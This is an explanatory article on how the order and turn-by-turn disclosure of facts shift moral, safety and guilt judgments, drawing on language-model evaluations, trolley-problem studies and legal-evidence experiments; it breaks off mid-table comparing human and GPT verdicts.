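# Order and piecemeal disclosure in language models' moral and safety judgments

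## What does it mean for a judgment to depend on the order of the facts?

An order effect is a change in judgment caused by the order in which the same material is presented. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) notes that people's moral judgments shift with the order in which an experimenter presents scenarios. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, now give moral advice too, and in every conversation they must decide whether a request is safe to help with. Users often give them the facts a few at a time, in whatever order they come to mind. If a model's judgment changes when the same facts are delivered differently, its advice depends partly on how the user happened to tell the story.

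Here, a moral judgment is a verdict on what someone ought to do or on who is at fault. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, a psychology paper, distinguishes four kinds: evaluations of good and bad, norm judgments about what is permissible, required or forbidden, judgments that an intentional act was wrong, and judgments of blame. People tend to want norm judgments and judgments of blame from a chat assistant, and researchers have a format for each. For norm judgments, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, have a simulated user ask "Should I do this?" and score the reply from −1 (definitely do not) to 1 (definitely do). For blame, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, take 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they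 behaved badly, and have models choose among five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or there is no verdict.

A safety judgment is a decision whether to help, to refuse or to intervene, for instance by urging someone to call a doctor. A model may have to make one even when nobody has asked a moral question. Suppose a user asks how to change the lock on a flat and mentions two messages later that a former partner still lives there. By then the model may already have explained how to do it. An adviser can take back moral advice at the end of a conversation but cannot undo help already given, so for safety the earlier judgments matter as much as the last one.

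### How a chat model reads a conversation

A chat model keeps no memory of a conversation between requests. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Conversation state* describes each request to a model as independent and stateless. To continue a conversation, the application resends the earlier messages and replies, with the new message at the end. OpenAI can also chain replies automatically, but it still bills all the earlier text as input. A turn is one user message and the model's reply. The context is all the text a model reads before it replies, including its own earlier replies.

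Piecemeal disclosure (giving the facts of a case over several turns) changes the text a model reads. Unlike a person, who can think about the first fact while waiting for the second, a model is unaffected by the time between turns unless the application writes the time into the text. When a user gives two facts in one message, the model reads both and then replies. When the user gives them in two turns, the model reads the first fact, then its own reply to that fact alone, then the second fact. If that reply contains a verdict, the verdict is an intermediate judgment, meaning one given before all the facts are in.

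Because the history is only text, an experimenter can write the model's earlier reply for it. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, did this with 22 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Armstrong gave a model a yes/no question, such as whether chess is a sport, inserted "Yes" or "No" as its answer, and then had it answer a different question about chess. The "Yes" and "No" versions of the conversation differed by only one token, a word or piece of a word that models read and write as a unit. That token shifted the odds of the next answer. These were survey questions, mostly not moral ones, but the result shows that a model's own words affect it as input.

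### One case, four deliveries

In an invented case, Nadia's building forbids pets, but her neighbour keeps a dog. She asks a chat model whether she should report him to the landlord. The one reason for reporting him is that the barking wakes her baby most nights, and the one reason against is that his wife died in the spring and the dog is his only company. Nadia can give either reason first, and she can give both in one message or spread them over two turns. Suppose the model's final verdicts are as follows.

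| Order of the reasons | Number of turns | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Barking, then bereavement | One message | Do not report |
| Bereavement, then barking | One message | Do not report |
| Barking, then bereavement | Two turns | Do not report |
| Bereavement, then barking | Two turns | Report |

To look for an order effect, hold the number of turns fixed and compare the two orders. In one message the order makes no difference. Over two turns it does: the model advises against reporting when the bereavement comes last, and for reporting when the barking comes last. The later reason wins both times, which makes this a recency effect, an order effect in which later material weighs more. Had the earlier reason won both times, it would have been a primacy effect. (Tennant and colleagues use the word "priming" for that.)

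Splitting the facts across two turns can also change the judgment, even when their order stays the same. When the barking comes first, the advice is the same either way, but when the bereavement comes first, it switches from silence in the one-message version to reporting in the two-turn version. This is a duration effect, a change in judgment between one-message and piecemeal delivery of the same facts, with duration measured in turns rather than minutes. Researchers can study it with sharding, which means splitting a complete case or instruction into pieces and revealing one per turn.

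Tennant and colleagues used this two-by-two design on 200 dilemmas, each with one reason for and one against. They ended every conversation with the same question, "So what do I do?" So the model also replied once before the final question in the one-message version, but only after seeing both reasons.

A single case proves little, so researchers measure how often the verdict changes across many cases. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the verdict reverses between two deliveries of the same case. If 30 of 200 cases reverse, the flip rate is 15%. The flip rate can be high even when the average judgment stays the same. If 15 of the 30 reversals go toward acting and 15 go away from it, the average doesn't change, but 30 people have still received the opposite advice. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports a similar gap between total and individual results for a model that grades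 other models' answers. Rerunning the same evaluation unchanged moved the total score by about a point but changed 21.2% of the individual outcomes.

Flip rates also depend on what a researcher counts as a reversal, so rates from different papers may not measure the same thing. Tennant and colleagues count a case as flipped when the score crosses from recommending the action to not recommending it, or back. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which reverses the order of two texts under comparison, also counts a pair as flipped when the model returns an unusable answer in either order, which can only raise the rate.

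### Three things that the literature calls "order"

Nadia's example and much of the work on legal judgment concern the order of facts within a case. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), models decided disputes between two parties. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model.

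Other experiments vary the order of whole cases. The model or person judges several complete dilemmas in a row, and an earlier one may affect the judgment of a later one. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), models responded to a series of healthcare scenarios within one session, so earlier scenarios and answers remained in the context. As a check, the researchers repeated the questions in separate single-turn conversations. Some answers moved up and others down, but no model moved consistently in one direction, and the study's main conclusions held.

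A judgment can also depend on the order of the answer options. A tester might offer "A: report, B: do not report" and then swap the two without changing the facts. A model that picks an answer because of its place in the list has a position bias. On highly ambiguous moral scenarios, *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) found that reversing the options flipped a model's verdict in 14.3% of pairs.

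A finding about one of these is weak evidence about the others. A model could ignore the layout of a menu and still give too much weight to whatever the user said last. Experiments can also mix them. In the legal study, reversing the parties moves the arguments and also moves the names between which the model chooses. The researchers tested separately for a steady preference for the first-named party, and concluded that the reversals go beyond it. (Some studies vary a further thing, whether the model gives its reasoning before or after its decision, as *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) does. That concerns the format of the reply and leaves the case alone.)

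### Path independence

Nadia's model lacks path independence, which means reaching the same judgment from the same facts by whatever order and number of steps they arrive. To put it exactly, let *F* be the set of facts in a case. A delivery *d* of *F* is an ordering of the facts together with a division of the ordered list into consecutive groups, one group per turn. Let *P*(*v* | *d*) be the probability that the model's verdict after the last turn is *v*. The model is path independent on *F* if

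*P*(*v* | *d*) = *P*(*v* | *d*′) for every verdict *v* and every two deliveries *d* and *d*′ of *F*.

We can order *n* facts in *n*! ways. We can then divide them into turns in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways, because each of the *n* − 1 gaps between neighbouring facts may or may not be a break between turns. Two facts allow 2 × 2 = 4 deliveries, which are the four in the table. Five facts allow 120 × 16 = 1,920, and ten allow nearly 1.9 billion, so any experiment on a realistic case tests only a small sample of the possible deliveries.

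In a piecemeal delivery the model's own replies are part of the path. If *f*₁ arrives in the first turn and *f*₂ in the second, and *r* stands for the reply to *f*₁, then

*P*(*v* | *d*) = Σᵣ *P*(*r* | *f*₁) · *P*(*v* | *f*₁, *r*, *f*₂).

The sum runs over every reply the model might have given. A model can therefore fail the test because the weight it gives a fact depends on where the fact appears in the text, or because a reply it gave before seeing all the facts biases what follows. We cannot distinguish these two causes from the final verdict alone.

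Exact equality is a strict standard, so a tester wants to know how far a model misses it. One measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) uses it on small models by swapping two observations in the input and measuring the distance between the predictions before and after. When there are only two possible verdicts, the distance is the absolute difference in the probability of either one. It ranges from zero, when the order had no influence, to one, when the order alone determined the verdict.

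A prompt is always a sequence, so there is no order-free version of the facts to use as the standard. For evidence whose order carries no information, *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) recommends averaging a model's answers over the admissible orderings instead of treating one arbitrary order as the task. According to *Predictable Compression Failures* (2025), next-token training rewards good prediction on average over orderings, so a model can come close to the ideal on average and still depart from it in each particular ordering.

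Path independence also does not guarantee good judgment, since a model that advised against acting in every case would pass the test perfectly. But the test can expose a fault without anyone knowing the right answer. Tennant and colleagues compare it to arithmetic, where a system that gives 4 for 3 + 1 and 5 for 1 + 3 must have made a mistake. The comparison assumes that the order carries no information, but a model is sometimes justified in changing its judgment when the order changes. Consistency training, which trains a model to behave the same way on inputs that differ only in something that should not matter, relies on the same assumption.

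### Why one answer per delivery is not enough

The definition compares probabilities because chat models normally choose each token by a weighted random draw, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts. A model that told Nadia to report with probability 0.6 in all four deliveries would be path independent. But if a tester asked it once in each of two deliveries, the answers would disagree with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. Over many cases like hers, the tester would record a flip rate of about 48% even though order had no effect.

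Comparing single answers can also hide a real effect. If a model answers "report" with probability 0.9 in one delivery and 0.7 in another, one answer from each will disagree 34% of the time (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7). But two answers from the same delivery will disagree 18% of the time at 0.9 and 42% of the time at 0.7, or 30% on average, so a shift of 20 percentage points adds only four points of disagreement. With two possible verdicts, disagreement between deliveries always exceeds the average disagreement within them by the square of the difference in probability, here 0.2² = 0.04. If the tester instead asks 100 times in each delivery and compares the totals, there will be about 90 "report" answers in one and 70 in the other, a gap more than three times its standard error.

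Reducing the randomness does not remove the problem. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, and at zero it should always pick the most likely one. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, reran identical prompts ten times at temperature zero on four models that graded other models' answers. Between 0.13% and about 10% of verdicts still flipped, depending on the grader. Consistency on moral questions also varies between models. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) resent identical prompts days or weeks later. Two Claude models gave the same answer 97.5% and 98.8% of the time, and a third model, run at temperature 1, did so only 85.6% of the time.

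A flip rate therefore needs to be compared with a noise floor, which is how often verdicts change when the same prompt is repeated. van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that their models gave different verdicts on repeated runs for 4% to 13% of dilemmas. Trivial edits to a story flipped 7.5% of verdicts, which is within that range and so is little evidence that the models are sensitive to such edits. Retelling the story from another point of view flipped 24.3%, well above the range. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) made a similar comparison on multiple-choice knowledge questions, using pairs of calls with the options in the same order and pairs with the options in different orders. For two of three closed models, reordering the options changed answers about as often as repeating the question did.

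Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, put each comparison to a model eight times and measure how often it makes each choice. Rerunning an unchanged baseline moved those frequencies by 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points on average across three sets of questions, while short cues in favour of one option moved them by 12 to 18 points.

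The noise floor has to be measured on the same prompt as the effect. The legal study compared its reversals with the models' consistency on disputes stripped of all arguments, which is a different question and may be easier or harder. Repeating the full prompt in an unchanged order would have been a closer control. To limit costs, Tennant and colleagues ran each conversation once, at temperature zero and with a fixed random seed, and they acknowledge that these settings are not entirely deterministic. Some of the individual flips they count are presumably noise. Their average shifts are more reliable, because this kind of noise should not systematically favour whichever consideration came last.

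## How does the order of dilemmas change people's moral judgments?

Psychologists studied order effects in moral judgment long before anyone gave moral dilemmas to chat models. They mostly used the trolley problem, a thought experiment that goes back to a 1967 paper by the philosopher Philippa Foot. In the Switch version, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In Push, also called the footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy person off a bridge into its path. Both actions kill one person and save five, yet most people approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of pushing.

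In the basic experiment, every participant judges both cases. Half of them, chosen at random, judge Switch first, and the rest judge Push first. The two halves should be alike on average, so if they rate Switch differently, the cause is that one half had already read and judged Push.

### Push lowers Switch, but Switch barely raises Push

Petrinovich and O'Neill ran some of the first experiments on order effects in moral judgment in 1996. In one, about 60 people rated three ways of saving five lives at the cost of one: diverting a trolley, giving a healthy person a fatal brain scan, and cutting up a healthy person for their organs. On a scale from −5 (strongly disagree with the act) to +5 (strongly agree), diverting the trolley averaged 2.9 when it came first and 1.5 when it came last. The other two ratings hardly changed. Petrinovich and O'Neill tested all three cases together and found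 no significant effect of order. *Order Effects in Moral Judgments* (Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel, 2011) reanalysed the trolley ratings alone and found that the drop was statistically significant.

A comparison chosen after seeing the data is weak evidence, but the same pattern appeared repeatedly. In a second set of cases from 1996, order affected judgments of Switch and a similar case with a button, but not judgments of pushing. When Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello (2008) gave people just Switch and Push, 94% accepted diverting the trolley if that case came first and 78% if it followed Push. In one order 46% accepted pushing, and in the other 48% did.

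Wiegmann and colleagues then tested the pattern in an experiment. Fifty people at the University of Göttingen rated five cases in which a railway employee named Karl could save three workers by doing something that would kill one stranger. The cases ran from Push, in which Karl pushes a person off a bridge, to Switch, in which he flips a switch, with the details changing a little each time. Half of the participants saw the cases in that order, and the other half saw them in reverse. After each case they rated whether Karl should act, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (absolutely). As a baseline, another 100 students had each rated a single case, so no earlier case could influence their ratings.

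| Case | Judged alone | Series starting with Switch | Series starting with Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 1.95 | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| Trap | 3.40 | 3.24 | 2.12 |
| Redirect | 4.15 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| Run Over | 4.40 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| Switch | 4.45 | 4.08 | 2.68 |

People who started with Switch gave ratings close to the baseline throughout, while people who started with Push remained affected by it. Twenty of the people who started with Push rejected pushing, and 17 of those 20 still rejected flipping the switch four cases later. In the group that started with Switch, 17 of 25 had approved of flipping the switch. The order of the cases therefore reversed the majority verdict on flipping the switch, which had not happened in the earlier studies.

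The small steps may explain why the effect was so large. Each case is so similar to the one before that people have no obvious point at which to change their minds. But Wiegmann and colleagues did not vary the size of the steps, so this explanation is a guess based on comparing experiments that also differ in other ways.

Fifty participants are also too few to show that order never affects judgments of Push. A much larger study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), found a small effect on Push. It had 1,418 people with graduate degrees rate such acts from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, crossing the neutral midpoint. Push averaged 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second. Order therefore affected both judgments,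 but it affected Switch more. Factors other than order can also change judgments of Push. *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options* reports that adding options that should make no difference raised people's ratings of pushing.

### Emotion or causal structure?

An early explanation was that a bad feeling carries over from one case to the next. It comes from the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, which holds that automatic emotional reactions lead people to say that killing one to save five is wrong, while slower, controlled reasoning leads them to say that it is right. In the account given in *Sacrificing objects instead of persons* (Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann, 2023), Push provokes an aversion that has not worn off when people reach Switch, so they condemn Switch more than they otherwise would. In the opposite order, people calmly weigh the costs and benefits of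 Switch, but this does not prevent the aversion when they reach Push.

Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014) proposed an explanation based on the causal structure of each case, without appealing to emotion. In Push, a single causal path runs from the shove, through the heavy person's death, to the rescue of the five. In Switch, the path forks, and diverting the trolley saves the five on one branch and kills one person on the other. On their account, people who judge Switch on its own attend mainly to the branch that saves lives, but those who have just judged Push are used to following a path from an action to a death. They notice the matching path in Switch, so the death becomes more prominent and they rate the action lower. Judging Switch first does not have a similar effect on Push, because no path in Push leads from the action to the rescue without passing through the death.

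To separate the two accounts, Wiegmann and Waldmann wrote a case in which someone pushes five people off the tracks to save them, and the train then kills a person further along. They found no order effect between this case and the ordinary Push case. If a lingering aversion were enough to lower the next rating, the order should have mattered. This was only one example, and Mihailov and colleagues looked for more by making the cases less emotional.

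The researchers first replicated the usual asymmetry with 162 people recruited online. They then replaced the shove with a trapdoor that someone opens by remote control. The gap between the two cases was again larger when Switch came first, but the shift was not significant for either case alone. They count this as evidence against the emotional account. However, the result is weak, and opening the trapdoor still kills someone, so some of the aversion presumably remains.

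The next two cases have no human victims. In one, a toy train is about to smash five teacups, and someone can divert it to a track where it will smash one. In the other, a toy truck threatens the cups, and the only way to stop it is to throw a cup at it. The causal structure is the same as in Switch and Push, but there is little to get upset about. The causal account therefore predicts the usual asymmetry, while the emotional account predicts no order effect.

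Neither prediction held up well. When 333 people judged whether the act broke a household rule against breaking teacups, order made no detectable difference. When 311 others judged whether the person *should* do it, they found diverting the train less acceptable after the throwing case, and throwing a cup more acceptable after the diverting case. The choice of question does not seem to explain why the first group showed no effect, because when the victims were human, people also rated Switch as more of a violation of the rule against killing if it followed Push, though this result fell just short of statistical significance.

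Mihailov and colleagues conclude that the evidence on the whole favours the causal account. They suggest that causal paths matter less when the victim is an object, because objects have no rights that limit what people may do to them. But they offered this suggestion after seeing the results. It also does not explain why throwing a cup became more acceptable, and they call the two-way effect a puzzle.

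Legal cases are harder for both accounts to explain. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) reports five studies in which 1,023 participants, nearly all of them laypeople, decided pairs of life-or-death cases. In one pair, a hospital patient wants to end his life there so that his organs can save two other people. He has multiple sclerosis in one version and long-term depression in the other. As with the trolley cases, the order affected people's verdicts on only one case in a pair. But in some pairs, that verdict moved away from the verdict on the earlier case. Neither a lingering bad feeling nor a wish to look consistent should have that effect. Another possibility is that the earlier case draws attention to some fact that people would otherwise overlook. The researchers tried to draw attention to such facts in other ways, but this did not reproduce the effect, so the asymmetry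 remains much better established than any explanation of it.

### Are philosophers any steadier?

Moral philosophers use verdicts on cases like these as evidence for and against general principles. If a verdict depends on which case someone read first, it is poor evidence. A popular reply, the expertise defence, is that philosophers are experts in their field, so laypeople's errors are not evidence about them. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, describe this defence as an analogy with law and mathematics. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) point out that it works only if philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's and are less influenced by irrelevant factors.

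Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested this on professional philosophers, academics in other fields and people outside academia. They used three kinds of paired cases: trolley problems; moral luck cases, where the same conduct, such as drunk driving, turns out to be harmless or fatal; and cases contrasting doing harm with letting it happen, such as snatching a life preserver from a drowning person or failing to offer one's own. For the trolley pair, they counted how many people rated Switch and Push the same. People do this more often when Push comes first, because they then rate Switch lower to match it.

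| Group | Same rating, Switch first | Same rating, Push first |
|---|---|---|
| Professional philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and a background in ethics | 50% | 75% |
| Other academics | 55% | 71% |
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |

Across all three kinds of case, the philosophers' judgments were no steadier than anyone else's. The 91 ethicists among them shifted the most, but that is a small sample, and the differences between groups could easily be due to chance.

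At the end, the participants also gave their opinion of the doctrine of double effect, the principle that harming someone as a means to a good outcome is worse than harming them as a foreseen side effect. It is the standard reason for treating Push and Switch differently. Schwitzgebel's blog post *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012) reports that 62% of philosophers who had seen Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had seen Push first. When the order of the moral luck pair worked in the same direction as the order of the trolley pair, the split was 70% to 28%. Schwitzgebel concluded that some philosophers were choosing principles to fit verdicts they had reached for other reasons.

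The 2015 study did not reproduce the effect of order on endorsement of the doctrine. 59% of philosophers endorsed it after seeing Switch first, and 62% after seeing Switch second. However, the conditions were not identical to those of the original study, and only 66 philosophers took a version close to it, too few for a proper comparison. For now, the evidence that order changes people's principles is much weaker than the evidence that it changes their verdicts.

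The verdicts shifted again, even though Schwitzgebel and Cushman had designed the study to give expertise the best chance of preventing it. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged Switch and either Push or a trapdoor version of Push. Across both groups, 24% rated Push and Switch equally when Switch came first, and 45% did when Push came first. For the trapdoor version, 46% rated the two cases equally when Switch came first, and 70% did when the trapdoor case came first.

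The experimenters asked half of the participants to reflect on arguments on both sides and on how they would respond to variants of the case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants spent a median of 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 for the others. They were also less likely to rate the two acts equally, so the instructions had some effect on their judgments, but the order effect was no smaller.

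Knowing the subject did not help either. Of the philosophers, 77% were already familiar with the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect, 40% said they had held a stable opinion about them before the study, and 20% claimed expertise on them. None of these groups showed a smaller order effect than the remaining philosophers. The result for the stable group is important because Regina Rini and others had discussed whether order might sway only philosophers who had no settled view. Among professors specialising in ethics, the share who rated the two trolley cases equally went from 26% with Switch first to 56% with Switch second, compared with 42% to 52% for all the other philosophers. The order effect was therefore larger among the ethicists, but the difference was not statistically significant. The subgroups were small enough that the study could have missed a modest benefit of expertise.

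Schwitzgebel and Cushman also found an order effect when people chose between a safe and a risky response to a disaster. Most people prefer the risky option when the outcomes are described as deaths and the safe one when they are described as lives saved. Participants who had already answered one version split more evenly on the other, and philosophers showed this effect as much as everyone else.

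Horvath and Wiegmann later tested five other irrelevant factors on moral philosophers and laypeople, and their results support the defence slightly more. Overall, the factors influenced both groups, and the size of the effect did not differ significantly between them. The only individual factor that clearly affected the philosophers was whether a description counted deaths or lives saved. Laypeople also changed their answers when the question mentioned the person who would be killed instead of the people who would be saved. In reply to a question from Schwitzgebel, Wiegmann conceded that this last result would not remain significant after correcting for multiple tests, though he would still bet on it.

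The evidence therefore goes against the expertise defence as a general claim about philosophers, though there may be individual exceptions. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that order would sway someone like Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the best-known work on the trolley problem, but they haven't found a level of expertise at which the effect disappears. Counting this evidence against the defence also assumes that the shifts are errors, while some philosophers argue that they can be a rational response to what people learned from the first case.

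### How large is the effect, and whose verdicts stay the same?

Cohen's *d*, a common measure of effect size, is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual ratings. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. For Switch, the effect of order was 0.62 in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 study, and 0.60 and 0.69 in two experiments by Mihailov and colleagues. For Push, it was 0.18 in the 2015 study. Changing the order moved ratings of Switch by one point on the seven-point scale, a bit under half the 2.3-point difference between Push and Switch when each came first.

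Three separate samples across these studies gave nearly the same figure for Switch, which is reassuring. Mihailov and colleagues also cite an estimate that about 70% of studies in experimental philosophy replicate, compared with less than half in social psychology.

We cannot tell from an average shift how many people would judge a case differently in a different order, because nobody in these studies judges the same case afresh in both orders. But the group figures do set limits. In one of these studies, 94% of people accepted diverting the trolley when Switch came first, and 78% did when it came second. If the two groups were alike, and leaving sampling error aside, at least 16% of people would give a different verdict depending on the order. At most 28% would, which is the 6% who rejected the act in one order plus the 22% who rejected it in the other. The remaining 72% to 84% would give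 the same verdict either way.

In the Göttingen experiment, which had the strongest effect, agreement with flipping the switch fell from 68% to 32% when Push came first, so at least 36% of verdicts depended on the order. The figures set no useful upper limit on that share, but it is possible that most verdicts did not depend on the order. If starting with Push only ever turns people against flipping the switch, the share is exactly 36%, and nearly two thirds of people would have answered the same in either order.

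### What carries over to models

All of these experiments vary the order of whole cases, whereas Nadia's example varied the order of the facts within a single case. Research on criminal trials is closer to her example. The trolley experiments most resemble a conversation in which a user asks a model about one dilemma and then about a similar one, with the first answer still in the context.

Participants usually have to give a verdict on the first case before they see the second, so we can't tell whether the shift comes from reading the first case or from committing to a verdict on it. Wiegmann and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings in their study might have differed without this constraint. The question would be easier to answer with a model, because an experimenter could present both cases before asking for any verdict, or write the model's first reply by hand, as Armstrong did. The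 same model could also judge both orders in separate conversations, which would let the experimenter count the reversals directly.

No experiment has turned up in which a model judges both Switch and Push in one conversation, in either order, though several come close. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) gave Switch to five leading models, and all five judged it permissible to pull the lever. Their agreement on a yes-or-no verdict could hide considerable shifts in judgment, since one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated its confidence at only 3 out of 5.

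*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) tested OpenAI's models with seven wordings of the lever question and four of the footbridge question. It warns that a prompt beginning "You know the Trolley Problem" may bring out a trained default answer instead of reasoning about the trade-off. This is a reason to test models on less famous pairs of dilemmas too, although familiarity with the dilemmas did not prevent order effects in philosophers. *TPvG* (2026) compares one-shot moral decisions with sequential ones, but its scenarios concern self-benefit, harm reduction and painful outcomes.

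*Do large language models rank moral values?* presents pairs of situations in both orders, but it puts both situations in a single prompt and asks which is morally worse. The model therefore compares them directly instead of judging the second after it has already judged the first. The paper treats it as unsettled whether order and wording affect models more than people.

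## Does the order of evidence change verdicts of guilt, in people and in models?

Unlike most trolley experiments, experiments on criminal evidence can separate the effect of reading evidence from the effect of giving a verdict on it. Experimenters reorder the facts within a single case and ask some people to judge guilt halfway through and others only at the end.

### Why judging item by item favours the latest evidence

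Psychologists often explain order effects in these experiments with the belief-adjustment model, which Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in 1992. It treats a belief as a number between 0 and 1, here the probability that the defendant is guilty, and each new item of evidence moves that number:

*C*ₙ = *C*ₙ₋₁ + *w*ₙ[*s*(*E*ₙ) − *R*]

*C*ₙ₋₁ is the belief before item *n*, and *C*ₙ is the belief after it. The strength of the item is *s*(*E*ₙ), *R* is the reference point against which the person compares it, and *w*ₙ is the weight it receives. In one version of the model, strength runs from −1 for strongly exonerating evidence to +1 for strongly incriminating evidence, and *R* is zero. (If *R* is higher, weak incriminating evidence can lower the belief in guilt, as *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* points out.)

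The weight is 1 − *C*ₙ₋₁ for incriminating evidence and *C*ₙ₋₁ for exonerating evidence, where *C*ₙ₋₁ is the current belief in guilt. The more firmly someone believes something, the more a negative item lowers the belief and the less a positive item raises it. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) call this a contrast or surprise effect in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*.

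Suppose a juror starts with a belief in guilt of 0.5 and hears one incriminating item of strength +0.6 and one exonerating item of strength −0.6. If the incriminating item comes first, the belief rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 and then falls to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.32, so the juror leans toward innocence. If the exonerating item comes first, the belief falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2 and then rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68, so the juror leans toward guilt. If the juror instead weighs both items together and adjusts once, the strengths cancel and the belief stays at 0.5 in either order.

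The gap between the two orders is always *pq* when one item is incriminating with strength *p* and the other is exonerating with strength −*q*, whatever the starting belief. When both items point the same way, the formula gives the same result in either order. Recency should therefore be larger when the evidence conflicts more sharply, and *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found that it was. Recency persisted in that study after participants were trained.

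A juror can update after each item without error by following Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability for revising beliefs. The rule multiplies the odds of guilt by one factor for each item, and the order of multiplication makes no difference. In the example, the incriminating item raises the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 0.8. An equally strong exonerating item should divide the odds by four and return the probability to 0.5. In the belief-adjustment model, the probability falls too far, to 0.32, because the exonerating item gets more weight at 0.8 than it would at 0.5.

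According to Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, Hogarth and Einhorn's model predicts that people who judge only once, at the end, will show a primacy effect in short, simple tasks. In complex tasks, such as legal cases, it predicts a recency effect, because people would save effort by updating their judgment as they went along.

### Do people have to judge along the way?

Qiao and Lagnado tested this with 159 people and a case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, a British solicitor wrongly convicted of murdering her two baby sons. The case had four items of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. People who judged after every item gave a final probability of guilt that averaged 0.67 when the prosecution evidence came last and 0.48 when the defence evidence did. Their verdicts also depended on the order. Another group judged only after each set of four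 items, and for them order made no significant difference.

In a second study, 93 people judged the first four items one at a time and the last four together. Their judgments of guilt averaged 61% with the prosecution last and 55% with the defence last, again not a significant difference. So recency effects seem to occur only when people judge the *last* evidence item by item. This counts against Hogarth and Einhorn's prediction for complex tasks, though Qiao and Lagnado concede that their task may not have been complex enough.

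Their participants also estimated how likely each item would be if the defendant were guilty and if she were innocent. When people judged item by item, their beliefs stayed close to what Bayes' rule implies given those estimates, but still showed the recency effect. Perhaps the order changed how strong each item seemed, rather than how people combined the items. The belief-adjustment formula can't represent this, because it gives each item a fixed strength.

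Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017), in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, started from a difference between legal systems. The prosecution makes the final closing argument in US federal trials, while German law gives the last word to the defendant. Across two studies, 553 participants considered the case of an employee accused of stealing from a company safe. Some were asked just once, halfway through the evidence, which way they were leaning. The researchers found recency in both studies, and stating a leaning did not change it.

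### Six Polish cases

Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025), in *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, tested whether legal professionals are less susceptible to order effects. They recruited 40 criminal court judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 defence attorneys and 40 people with no legal background, all in Poland. Everyone read summaries of the same six real criminal cases, each with an incriminating part and an exonerating part, and the researchers varied which part came first. Participants rated guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty) at the end of every case, and for three cases they also gave a rating after the first part.

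Ratings were higher when the incriminating part came last. Converted to the ten-point scale, the difference was about 1.9 points for lay people, 1.3 for judges, 1.1 for prosecutors and 0.7 for attorneys. The average effect was smaller among the professionals, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant, and with only 18 prosecutors and 22 attorneys the study could easily have missed a real difference. Expertise did not remove the order effect, just as it did not for philosophers judging trolley cases.

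The participants read the cases in paper booklets at home, so nobody could check that they read the two parts in the intended order. A smaller laboratory study with psychology students also found a recency effect.

### The same cases given to GPT-4o and GPT-5.2

Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, gave English translations of these six cases to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o (2024) and GPT-5.2 (2025). Each trial was a new conversation about one randomly chosen case, with the order of its parts and the number of ratings also chosen at random. The model had to answer with only a number from 1 to 10. In trials with two ratings, the first stayed in the context when the model gave the second. The researchers ran 720 trials for each model and each prompt, to match the 715 final ratings from the human participants.

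These are the mean final ratings with the ordinary instructions. The last column is the order effect (the fourth column minus the third).

| Who judged | Ratings given | Exonerating part last | Incriminating part last | Order effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | One | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People | Two | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | One | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o | Two | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
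| GPT-5.2 | One | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
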